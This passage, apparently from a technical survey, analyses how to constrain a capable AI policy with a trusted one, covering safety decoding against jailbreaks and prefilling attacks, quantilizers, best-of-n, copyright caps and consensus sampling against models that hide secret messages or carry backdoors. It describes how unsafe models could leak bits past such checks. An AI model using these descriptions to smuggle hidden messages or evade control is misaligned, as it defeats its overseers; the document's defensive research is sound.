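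In the product, a zero from either policy is a veto. C falls to 0.017, and the harmless actions earn 0.683. But the capable policy has a veto too. If it gave C a probability of 1, it would rule out everything else, and the product would play C every time at any weight above zero. The average would play it only half the time. Near-zeros have a similar effect: with 0.999 on C and 0.001 on A, the capable policy gets C up to 0.25. The product protects only when the capable policy also considers the safe actions plausible. (Taking the smaller of the two probabilities, without rescaling, avoids this.)

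For a single choice, a designer can use the product to strengthen the KL penalty after training. If training with coefficient β reached its optimum, *p* is proportional to *q* times e^(*r*/β). The product is then proportional to *q* times e^(*wr*/β), which is the optimum for a penalty coefficient of β/*w*. In the running example, the policy trained at β = 0.02 plays C with probability 0.142. Multiplying it with the trusted policy at *w* = 0.4 gives the policy for β = 0.05, which plays C with probability 0.008.

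### Mixing once per response or at every token

A system can also choose one model at random and let it write the whole response. The probability of each response is then exactly the weighted average of its probabilities under the two models. Mixing at every token gives a different result, because each token changes the text that both models continue. This can produce responses that neither model would write, such as an apology for refusing a request followed by the requested content.

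When a single bad step is enough to do harm, mixing the two policies at every step is worse than choosing one at random for the whole run. Suppose the running example's four-way choice comes up a hundred times in a run. If the system picks one policy at the start, with equal chances, C occurs at least once in about half of all runs. If it averages the policies' probabilities at every step, C occurs in practically all runs. If it multiplies them instead, C occurs in 82 per cent of runs.

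When the harm takes many tokens, mixing at every token can be much safer than choosing one model for the whole response, but only if the trusted model sometimes breaks off a harmful answer that has already begun. Suppose the capable model is certain to write a harmful answer of 100 tokens, and the trusted model is certain to refuse at the first token. With equal weights, half of all responses begin harmfully under either scheme. If the trusted model would continue any answer already begun, all of those responses run to the end. If it instead has a 10 per cent chance of breaking off at each later token, the mixture has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and only 0.3 per cent of all responses are complete harmful answers.

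### Steering the first two tokens

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that the later ones here build on or adapt. It found that even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeded, the tokens that begin a refusal were still among the model's most probable, though far less probable than those that begin a compliant answer. The method raises the probability of these refusal tokens.

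The trusted model is a copy of the original, fine-tuned on the original's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens, the system does the following:

1. It lists each model's *k* most probable tokens and increases *k* until at least five tokens are on both lists. Only those tokens stay in play.
2. It scores each of them as *p* + α(*q* − *p*), where *p* is the original model's probability and *q* the trusted copy's.
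3. It rescales the scores and picks a token.

The original model then generates the rest alone. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, so the score is three times the trusted probability minus twice the original one. This extrapolates away from the original model, whereas an α between 0 and 1 would give an ordinary average. The score is negative for any token whose probability under the original model is more than 1.5 times its probability under the trusted copy.

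This removes the average's floor, but it penalises everything the capable policy prefers, whether good or bad. In the running example, B and C both score below zero, so the system picks A. SafeDecoding avoids most of this problem because its two models are nearly identical and should differ mainly on requests that call for a refusal.

Xu and colleagues tested five open models of about 7 billion parameters. On Vicuna, which had weak safety training, the attack success rate on six jailbreak benchmarks fell from 40–100 per cent to 0–9 per cent. On Llama 2 it fell from at most 32 per cent to at most 4 per cent. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Generating a token took 7 per cent longer with Vicuna and 3 per cent longer with Llama 2.

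These success rates count any response that contains a stock refusal phrase as a failed attack. This favors a method that steers only the opening, because the model can refuse and then comply, as it did in 31 of 250 responses. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each response, and those ratings fell too.

### Switching when the models disagree

Fine-tuning a copy of a very large model is expensive, so a small trusted model would be more practical. But in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found that when they used a small model directly in SafeDecoding, a high weight on it badly damaged the large model's performance in mathematics, and a low weight didn't make the large model safe enough.

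One method varies the mixture according to how much the models disagree. The trusted model is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. It drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model checks them in one pass, which is faster than running the large model once per token. For each block of seven tokens, the system computes the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and the combined rule accepted. Harmful requests tend to produce a low ratio because the small model drafts a refusal while the large one starts to comply.

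The match ratio decides which tokens are candidates and how much weight the small model gets:

- When the ratio is high, the candidates are the tokens near the top of both models' lists (the intersection), and the small model has a weight of 0.3. If none of the large model's top few choices is among them, the large model's own list takes over.
- When the ratio is low, the candidates are the top ten tokens of either model (the union), and the small model's weight rises to 0.8. The union admits refusals that the large model ranks too low to survive an intersection.

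The threshold starts at 0.6 and drops while the system stays in the same mode, because the models agree more as the text gets longer. The paper's appendix states the test backwards, but its main text and diagram assign the union to low ratios. The system makes a hard switch between two blends, and both models keep some weight in each.

Because averaging puts a floor under each token's probability, a harmful token that the large model is certain of should keep at least a fifth of the probability even in union mode. It rarely appears because the system decodes greedily, always choosing the most probable token. That token is a refusal whenever the small model gives the refusal a probability more than 0.25 above the harmful token's. Greedy decoding therefore acts as another hard switch inside the average, whereas random sampling would produce the harmful token at least a fifth of the time. Xu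 and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. Attack success rose with p, as harmful tokens that the method had demoted could be sampled again.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2, and used another language model, Qwen-max, to judge the responses. Their main benchmark was prefilling, where the response already begins with 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Attack success on Llama 2 7B fell from about 34 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. Performance fell mostly in school mathematics. On GSM8K, scored by word overlap, Llama 2 13B fell from 32.3 to 26.5, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8 to 75.2. False refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests barely changed on Llama 2 7B, at 20.8 per cent against 20.0. Because the small model drafts ahead, the three main models generated each token in 71 to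 92 per cent of the usual time.

*SafeThinker* goes further and ignores the capable model when the two models' probabilities differ too much. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the two probability lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap. If the similarity is at least 0.2, the system averages the lists, with a weight of 0.8 on the trusted model. Otherwise, it takes the trusted model's most probable token. Like SafeDecoding, it does this for only two tokens.

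The trusted model is again a fine-tuned twin of the original. Before any mixing, a classifier sends requests it considers harmful to a fixed refusal and those it considers benign to the twin alone, so only uncertain requests reach the mixing step. Attack success, judged by DeepSeek, fell on every benchmark:

| Capable model | Five jailbreak benchmarks, before | After | MT-Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
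| Llama 3 8B | 7–23% | 0–0.2% | 6.56 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28–85% | 0–9.4% | 7.01 | 6.92 |

GSM8K scores hardly moved, and Fang and colleagues describe the added running time as negligible, though the second model takes up memory.

These results are hard to credit to the handover. Cosine similarity between probability lists can't be negative, so a threshold of zero turns the handover off. When Fang and colleagues tried this, attack success on the 10-token prefilling benchmark rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent, and the other benchmarks changed by less than half a point. The utility scores also provide little evidence about mixing. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier sent all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 152 of the 160 MT-Bench prompts to the twin alone.

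Whether to mix at all can also depend on how much the two models disagree. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that keeps a running sum of the total variation distance between the models at each token, giving older values less weight. When the sum crosses a threshold, the system mixes for one token and resets the gate. Otherwise the capable model chooses alone. With the gate, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.8 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 81.5 unprotected, 68.7 under SafeDecoding and 69.1 under the speculative method.

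Shen and colleagues also tried a range of fixed weights and found none that gave both high safety and high utility. Their system therefore sets the trusted model's weight to 0.9 for risky requests and 0.1 for the rest. The capable model rates the risk itself before it answers. This may be fine for a model that outsiders are trying to trick, but it would work poorly for a model whose own aims are in doubt, because its rating helps determine how strongly it is constrained.

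### Models with different vocabularies

All these methods need both models to divide text into the same tokens. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), built for specialist models in medicine, finance and mathematics, removes this requirement. Specialist training often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the safest available model to pair it with may come from a different model family.

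AlignBeam takes the trusted model's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text and re-encodes it in the capable model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, it averages the two models' probabilities for that token, with equal weights by default. When the models are unrelated, about 12 per cent of the tokens become several tokens, and the default version drops them.

A token outside the trusted model's top 50 gets zero probability, however strongly the capable model favours it. The trusted model therefore has a hard veto, even though the method looks like an average, and the floor applies only to tokens in its top 50. The shortlists in SafeDecoding and SafeThinker work similarly, except that either model can exclude a token.

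The system starts three responses, one from each of the three tokens with the highest mixed probabilities, and keeps mixing the two models' probabilities until each response is usually six tokens long. The capable model then finishes all three alone, and a small judge model returns the one it rates safest. The handover to the capable model and the judge's selection are both hard switches.

Chawla and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B as the trusted model and identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. Across five capable models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and from 25.9 to 76.4 per cent on the standard part of HarmBench. With the same trusted model, Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 16.4 to 87.3 per cent, so the trusted model can be far smaller than the one it constrains.

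Part of AlignBeam's gain in refusals does not depend on the second model's alignment training. When Chawla and colleagues replaced that model with a version that had none, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 69.4 per cent of AdvBench prompts, up from 17.5 per cent without AlignBeam. They attribute this part of the gain to the search over several responses.

The method took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unprotected model, or about twice as long in a faster mode with one response and no judge. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 11.0 to 22.3 per cent. Accuracy on GSM8K and a medical test fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but those runs used the faster mode and a more permissive prompt for the trusted model, so they don't measure the loss of accuracy under the full safety setting.

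### Whether the first few tokens are enough

Steering only the opening of a response takes little compute and, for direct requests, produces most of the increase in refusals. With Llama 3.1 8B, Chawla and colleagues varied how many tokens AlignBeam mixed. The search alone raised refusals on AdvBench from 17.5 to 30.4 per cent. Mixing three tokens raised them to 92.7 per cent, and mixing twenty raised them to 97.3 per cent.

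Mixing works less well when the model can recover from a refusal. DeepSeek-Math, a mathematics model with no training in what should follow "I cannot", would refuse for six tokens and then give the harmful answer. Mixing for twenty tokens made this less common but didn't stop it. On WildJailbreak, where the harmful content is spread over several sentences, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21.0 per cent.

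Prefilling is the most direct test, because the harmful answer has already begun when the system takes control. The table gives attack success, in per cent, for openings of 20 tokens:

| Tested by | Capable model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and Cheng | Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 5.8 |
| Wang, Zhu and Cheng | Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 10.3 |
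| Shen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 32.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 2.7 | 13.3 | 0.9 |

SafeDecoding gives almost no protection here. Its trusted model was trained to refuse at the start of a response, so it helps little once an answer is under way. The speculative method does much better, although its result on Vicuna was three times worse when Shen and colleagues repeated the test. Their own gated method, using the same small trusted model, brought Vicuna's figure down to 3.9 per cent.

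The number of steered tokens is only part of the explanation. When Fang and colleagues sent every request through *SafeThinker*'s mixing step, two steered tokens after a 20-token harmful opening cut attack success on Llama 3 8B from 78.8 to 7.9 per cent. Their trusted model, like the trusted model in the 100-token calculation, had learned to break off a harmful answer. But such a model also needs the right mixing rule. When Shen and colleagues used the speculative method's trusted model in SafeDecoding, attack success on the same benchmark fell to 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 58.5 per cent for Vicuna.

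Another danger is that the trusted model may be the less safe of the two, as the last row of the table suggests. Qwen3 resisted almost all prefilling on its own, but SafeDecoding made it about five times as vulnerable. Chawla and colleagues had a similar result when they applied AlignBeam to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that already had safety training. Its share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, according to that benchmark's own judge, fell from 62.2 to 52.0 per cent.

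## Capping how far the trusted policy's probabilities can be raised

A ratio cap limits how many times likelier any outcome may become than under the trusted policy. If π is the constrained policy, *q* the trusted policy and *c* the cap, every outcome *x* must satisfy

$$\pi(x) \le c\, q(x)$$

Summing this over any set *U* of outcomes gives

$$\pi(U) = \sum_{x \in U} \pi(x) \le c \sum_{x \in U} q(x) = c\, q(U)$$

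If no outcome can become more than *c* times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, neither can any set *U* of bad outcomes. The designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes belong to *U*, and only has to believe that the trusted policy rarely produces them, so the limit also covers harms that nobody has thought of or could recognise in the output. Weighting each outcome by the harm it does shows that expected harm is also at most *c* times its value under the trusted policy. A KL budget gives no comparable guarantee for rare events.

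The cap limits good outcomes as much as bad ones. If the trusted policy played B only once in 10,000 times, a cap of 10 would allow B at most once in 1,000. A capped policy must also stay somewhat random, because the outcomes it uses must have a total probability of at least 1/*c* under the trusted policy.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that maximises its score. It ranks the trusted policy's actions by score, keeps the top fraction by probability, and picks at random from that fraction. Keeping the top tenth makes each remaining action ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the cap is 10.

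In the running example, the top tenth consists of all of C (0.0001), all of B (0.0899) and 0.01 of A's probability. Other caps work the same way:

| Cap | A (slow, safe) | B (fast, good) | C (harmful) | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted policy) | 0.90 | 0.0899 | 0.0001 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.910 |
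| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For a given cap, the quantilizer earns the highest measured reward possible, because it gives the best-scoring actions all the probability the cap allows. With a cap of about 11, it earns a reward of 0.900 and gives C a probability of 0.0011. The KL penalty with β = 0.05 earned almost the same reward but made C seven times as likely.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that a quantilizer keeping the top tenth has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted policy, and one keeping the top hundredth has at most 100 times. Suppose each use of C does hidden damage of 100. The trusted policy's expected damage is 0.01, and its net value is 0.521. With a cap of 10, the expected damage is 0.1 and the net value is 0.760. With a cap of 100, the expected damage is 1, which wipes out the whole reward.

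The guarantee depends on how the measured reward can differ from true performance. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the measured reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part isn't too bad on average in human demonstrations. If actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance. If hidden gains can also be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. For example, the slow action A might prevent accidents that B causes. The demonstrations would then look fine on average, but a quantilizer would keep B and discard most of A. If hidden losses are limited but gains aren't, either imitation or outright maximisation has the best guarantee.

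Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks they beat a reinforcement learner that exploited the wrong reward. The strictest quantilizer, which kept the top 1 per cent, was much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution, so the experiment is a weak test of the theorem, but a real system would have the same problem.

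### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-*n* sampling, the trusted model writes *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The ratio cap is *n*, because a response can be returned only if it is among the *n* drafts, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its probability under the trusted model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let *F* be the chance that one draft scores no higher than *x*, and *F*⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

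$$\pi_n(x) = F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$$

With ten drafts, the probabilities in the running example are 0.389 for A, 0.610 for B and 0.001 for C, and the average reward is 0.744. C is as likely as under the quantilizer with the same cap, but the average reward is lower because in 39 per cent of cases no draft is better than A. It takes 25 drafts to match the quantilizer's average reward of 0.860, and the probability of C then rises to 0.0025.

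As the batch grows, the system can approach the exact quantilizer while the cap stays at 10. Suppose it draws *N* drafts, keeps the best tenth and returns one of those at random. On average, *N* × *q*(*x*) of the drafts are *x*, and each has at most a 10/*N* chance of being returned, so the probability of returning *x* is at most 10 × *q*(*x*).

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the trusted model is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that many papers state as the exact value. If the trusted model chooses between two responses with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without bound as *n* increases. In the running example with ten drafts, the divergence is 0.84 nats and the formula gives 1.40. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to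 the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio at infinite order. At infinite order the limit is ln *n*, which is equivalent to the ratio cap.

### Near access-freeness

Quantilizers and best-of-n start from the trusted policy and use a score to choose among its outputs. A system can also start from a capable model and restrain it with a ratio cap. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) developed this approach for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. For any book, their trusted policy is a model trained without that book, which could reproduce it only by accident. They call a model *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work, no output is more than 2^*k* times as likely as it is under a model that never saw that work.

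Training a separate model without each work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models is safe because it was trained without that work. Their combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, they sum to the overlap between the two models, so the ratio cap is 1 divided by the overlap.

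Another version draws outputs from a model trained on all the data and discards any whose probability is too many times higher than under one of the half-data models. In the running example, C is 5,000 times likelier under the capable policy than under the trusted one, so with a threshold of 10 the system discards it and draws again. This leaves A at 0.1 and B at 0.9, with no C. The method is a hard switch that tests probabilities instead of content. It guarantees only a cap on how many times likelier an output can be than under the trusted policy. Discarding outputs makes the rest likelier, so the cap is the threshold divided by the share of draws that pass, or about 20 here. A harmful action with a ratio just under 10 would pass every time.

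Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image generator that had memorised two pictures, copies of which made up about 2 per cent of its training set. They set the threshold at 2⁵⁰⁰. The system rejected 3.5 per cent of images, and none of 2,000 sampled outputs copied either picture. Whether a cap is tight enough depends on how rare the harm is under the trusted policy. A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ can still be a useful limit here, since they estimate that a model that had never seen a picture would produce it with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

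### Consensus sampling

The copyright method assumes honest models that have merely memorised different things. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends it to models that may be hostile. It addresses harms that no inspection can find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Such an output can still stand out because the model that planted the message gives it a much higher probability than the others do.

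The algorithm takes *k* models, a number *s* of them that the designer assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and draws a candidate output from it.
2. It computes the candidate's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the candidate with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*.

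If it has accepted nothing after *R* rounds, it abstains.

This provably limits the risk of returning an unsafe output. In each round, the chance of drawing a particular output *y* is the average of the probabilities that all *k* models give it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of returning *y* in that round is at most the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the *s* safe models, whichever they are. Adding up these chances over any set of unsafe outputs shows that the risk in each round is at most the safe models' average risk, so the total risk over *R* rounds is at most *R* times that average.

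Let *Z* be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. Each round succeeds with probability *Z*, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*. With one trusted policy, one capable policy and *s* = 1, *Z* is simply their overlap. In the running example this is 0.05 + 0.0899 + 0.0001, or 0.14:

| Rounds | Abstains | A (slow, safe) | B (fast, good) | C (harmful) |
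|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.189 | 0.340 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.340 | 0.611 | 0.0007 |

More rounds raise every action's probability by the same factor, so the average reward of the answers the algorithm gives is always 0.757. The ratio of its probabilities to the trusted policy's also never exceeds 1/*Z*, or about 7, however many rounds the designer allows. When the algorithm abstains, something else has to act. If the trusted policy takes over after five rounds, C stays at about 0.0004 and the overall average reward is 0.651.

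With only one safe model out of two, the capable policy can force abstention by giving no probability to anything the trusted policy would do. A safe majority prevents this, because at least one of the *s* smallest probabilities then always belongs to a safe model. Kalai and colleagues prove that with three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^*R*, or 12 per cent after 20 rounds. They also prove that no other method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

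The safe models must also fail independently. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas some jailbreak prompts already work on many models. The algorithm also discards a brilliant answer that only one model could have produced, which Kalai and colleagues accept because that model could be the malicious one.

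### Influence measured in bits

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information the unsafe models can put into an answer. They describe another procedure with exactly the same output probabilities:

1. Draw *R* candidates from the safe models.
2. Let a selector that knows everything about the unsafe models choose one of the candidates, or choose to abstain.

The selector has *R* + 1 options, so the unsafe models can influence each answer only through a single choice, which carries at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits. With three rounds, the limit is 2 bits per answer.

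This limit applies to each answer separately, so at 2 bits each, 128 answers could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The copyright method has a similar gap. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Near access-freeness gives no guarantee across many prompts, or even for one prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

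### Two experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source was uniform, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source was uniform except that it fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to spell a secret message. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each number of rounds from one to five.

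The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly. A one-bit secret appears by chance in about half of the safe sources' strings, so there is little to suppress. A 16-bit secret appears by chance in about one in 65,000 strings. Even after five rounds, the theorem limits its probability to about one in 9,000, whereas a simple average of the sources would produce it at least one time in three. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, so the algorithm abstains at most 6 per cent of the time after five rounds.

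The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that the third source made.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
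| 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a true rate of up to 12 per cent would be consistent with seeing no hidden numbers. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it was an easy one because the unsafe source put all its probability on one image and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The formula predicts abstention rates of about 50, 25, 13 and 6 per cent, which fits the results given so few prompts. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether separately trained models overlap enough.

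### Why long texts overlap so little

Small differences in style can leave two harmless models with almost no overlap. Suppose every token has two equally good choices, and one model picks the first with probability 0.6 while the other picks it with probability 0.4. The overlap is 0.8 for one token, about 0.004 for 200 tokens and less than one in a billion for 1,000. If one model were the trusted policy and the other the capable one, consensus sampling would need about 4 billion rounds to answer half of all requests with a 1,000-token text. The cap on how far it can raise the trusted policy's probabilities would then also be in the billions, which is too high to provide protection.

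Kalai and colleagues regard low overlap as the main obstacle, and note that Vyas and colleagues found it even between models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues also point out that low overlap isn't inevitable, because good language models tend to continue in whatever style a text has already adopted. If the models in the example differed only in the probabilities they gave to the first choice, their overlap would stay at 0.8 at any length.

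The simplest remedy is to use the method for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas or identifying a fact. Kalai and colleagues also propose steering all the models towards a common distribution. A small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write the final text, while larger models supply short hints and check the result. Alternatively, the common distribution could be the small model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass a test, such as valid proofs of a theorem. The larger models could find valid proofs that the small model would rarely find on its own. Developers could also train large models to stay close to the small one. Kalai and colleagues have not yet tested these ideas.

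A looser version multiplies every acceptance probability by 2^*L*, capped at 1. This reduces abstention, but it multiplies the risk limit by 2^*L* and lets through another *L* bits. It may still be reasonable if an attacker who can't see the safe models has little chance of matching them.

### Caps on each token multiply

Capping each token separately might avoid the problem, since overlap is high for a single token, but it allows large increases over a whole text because the factors multiply. With a cap of 1.1 per token, a 200-token response can become 1.1²⁰⁰ (about 190 million) times likelier.

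How much this matters depends on whether the harm takes one step or many. Suppose the running example's choice comes up a hundred times, with a cap of 10 each time. The chance of playing C at least once rises from 1.0 to 9.5 per cent, still roughly tenfold. But a disaster that required C five times in a row could become 100,000 times more likely. A single cap of 10 on the whole run prevents this but removes nearly all the benefit. The best tenth of the trusted policy's runs earn only about 0.55 per choice, compared with 0.860 under the cap at each step. MIRI also mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

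Per-token caps can still help prevent copying, even though they multiply over a passage, because a safe model is so unlikely to produce any particular long passage. With two language models of 350 million parameters, Vyas and colleagues found an average cap of 0.228 bits per token, while the average uncertainty about the next token was 3.2 bits. Over 200 tokens, the cap adds up to a factor of about 50 trillion. But a safe model would produce a typical passage of that length with a probability of around 2⁻⁶⁴⁵, so the chance of copying it stays negligible. The same factor would place no limit on a harmful answer that the trusted model gives one time in a million.

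The average also obscures the passages that matter most. If one model has memorised a text, it gives nearly all its probability to the next word, and both the smaller-probability rule and the product then favour that word too. The system can therefore copy the whole text while raising each word's probability by only a modest factor.

CP-Fuse, which Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, avoids this by tracking how likely the text so far is under each model. Like the product, it multiplies the models' probabilities, but it gives less weight to the model that has given the text a higher probability. Abad and colleagues prove that if the text so far is likelier under one model, CP-Fuse either sets the next-token probabilities so that the text's expected log-probability is equal under both models, or follows the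 other model entirely. This balancing property is weaker than a cap on the probability of copying.

To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues trained pairs of 7-billion-parameter models until each model had memorised its own 3,000 examples. CP-Fuse reduced copying more than 25-fold while preserving the quality of text and code. An earlier version, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), also found substantially more memorised text under the token-by-token product.

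### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same *R* rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists up to *s* candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the *n* − *s* largest probabilities assigned by the *n* models. It then returns the candidate with the highest sum, which unsafe models can inflate.

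The risk limit gains an extra term. If μ is the safe models' average risk and ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe, the total risk is at most

$$R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\,\rho$$

The paper treats the extra term as negligible, which requires a safe majority and enough overlap that the algorithm rarely reaches the last step. In the running example, five rounds give C a probability of 0.0015, or 15 times its trusted probability, with no abstentions and an average reward of 0.767. With one round, the algorithm returns whatever it drew, so it is a simple average and plays C a quarter of the time. On long texts with tiny overlap, the algorithm would reach the last step almost every time, and the formula would guarantee almost nothing.

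The paper reports a fivefold gain in its "safe rate", the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model. That measure counts abstentions as failures. The table separates them, in per cent of runs, for simulated model groups based on Qwen models' outputs:

| Setting | Algorithm | Safe model's answer | Unsafe model's answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20 | 8 | 72 |
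| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1 | 16 | 83 |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 68 | 32 | 0 |

A higher share of the reliable version's answers come from safe models, but about twice as many of its runs end with an answer from an unsafe one. Neither figure measures harm directly. Consensus sampling readily accepts an unsafe model's candidate when the safe models were about as likely to produce it, and such an answer may be harmless.

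## Blending control signals in physical systems

In a physical system, an action is often a number, such as a steering angle or a motor force, so the system can average the two policies' commands instead of their probabilities. This isn't possible in the running example, because there is no action halfway between B and D.

Averaging two policies' action probabilities can have very different results from averaging their commands. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and its steering command runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The trusted policy steers at −0.5 and the capable policy at +0.5, and either command takes the car safely past. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights means picking one of these commands at random, so the car passes on one side or the other. Averaging the commands with equal weights gives 0, and the car hits the obstacle.

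Random choice is safe here only if the system keeps its choice. If it picked again many times a second, the left and right commands would largely cancel out and the car would still head for the obstacle. When the system picks one policy for the whole run, its risk is the weighted average of the two policies' risks, a property that *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses in a proof. Averaging the commands can be riskier than following either policy alone, and two policies that never crash can produce a blend that always crashes.

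### Gaps in the permitted set

The average fails because the commands that avoid the obstacle do not form a convex set, which is a set that contains every point between any two of its members. The car's steering range is convex, so the steering can carry out the average of any two commands it can carry out, and Cao and colleagues rely on this property in their design. If every command between −0.2 and +0.2 leads to a collision, the blend is safe only when one policy has more than 70 per cent of the weight. A gradual handover from one policy to the other would pass through the unsafe range.

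Engineers who combine a human operator's commands with a robot's have known for at least a decade that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) pointed this out, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) added that it can happen even when nothing in the scene moves, and that it is hard to predict when it will. The 2016 paper attributes the problem to the assumption that the operator and the robot each have only one possible course of action. The blend therefore does not account for the possibility that the operator would have been equally happy to pass an obstacle on the side the robot chose.

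*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) searched automatically for failures of a simulated robot arm. It found collisions even when the simulated human was nearly optimal, because the human and the robot sometimes aimed for opposite sides of the obstacle. Linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods in shared control, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

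### Two stable controllers with an unstable blend

Averaging can also fail when there are no obstacles. A controller is stabilising if it brings the system back to its target state, which is zero in what follows. In a linear system with a linear controller, each step multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix, called the closed-loop matrix. Averaging two controllers' commands averages their matrices in the same proportions. Consider these two:

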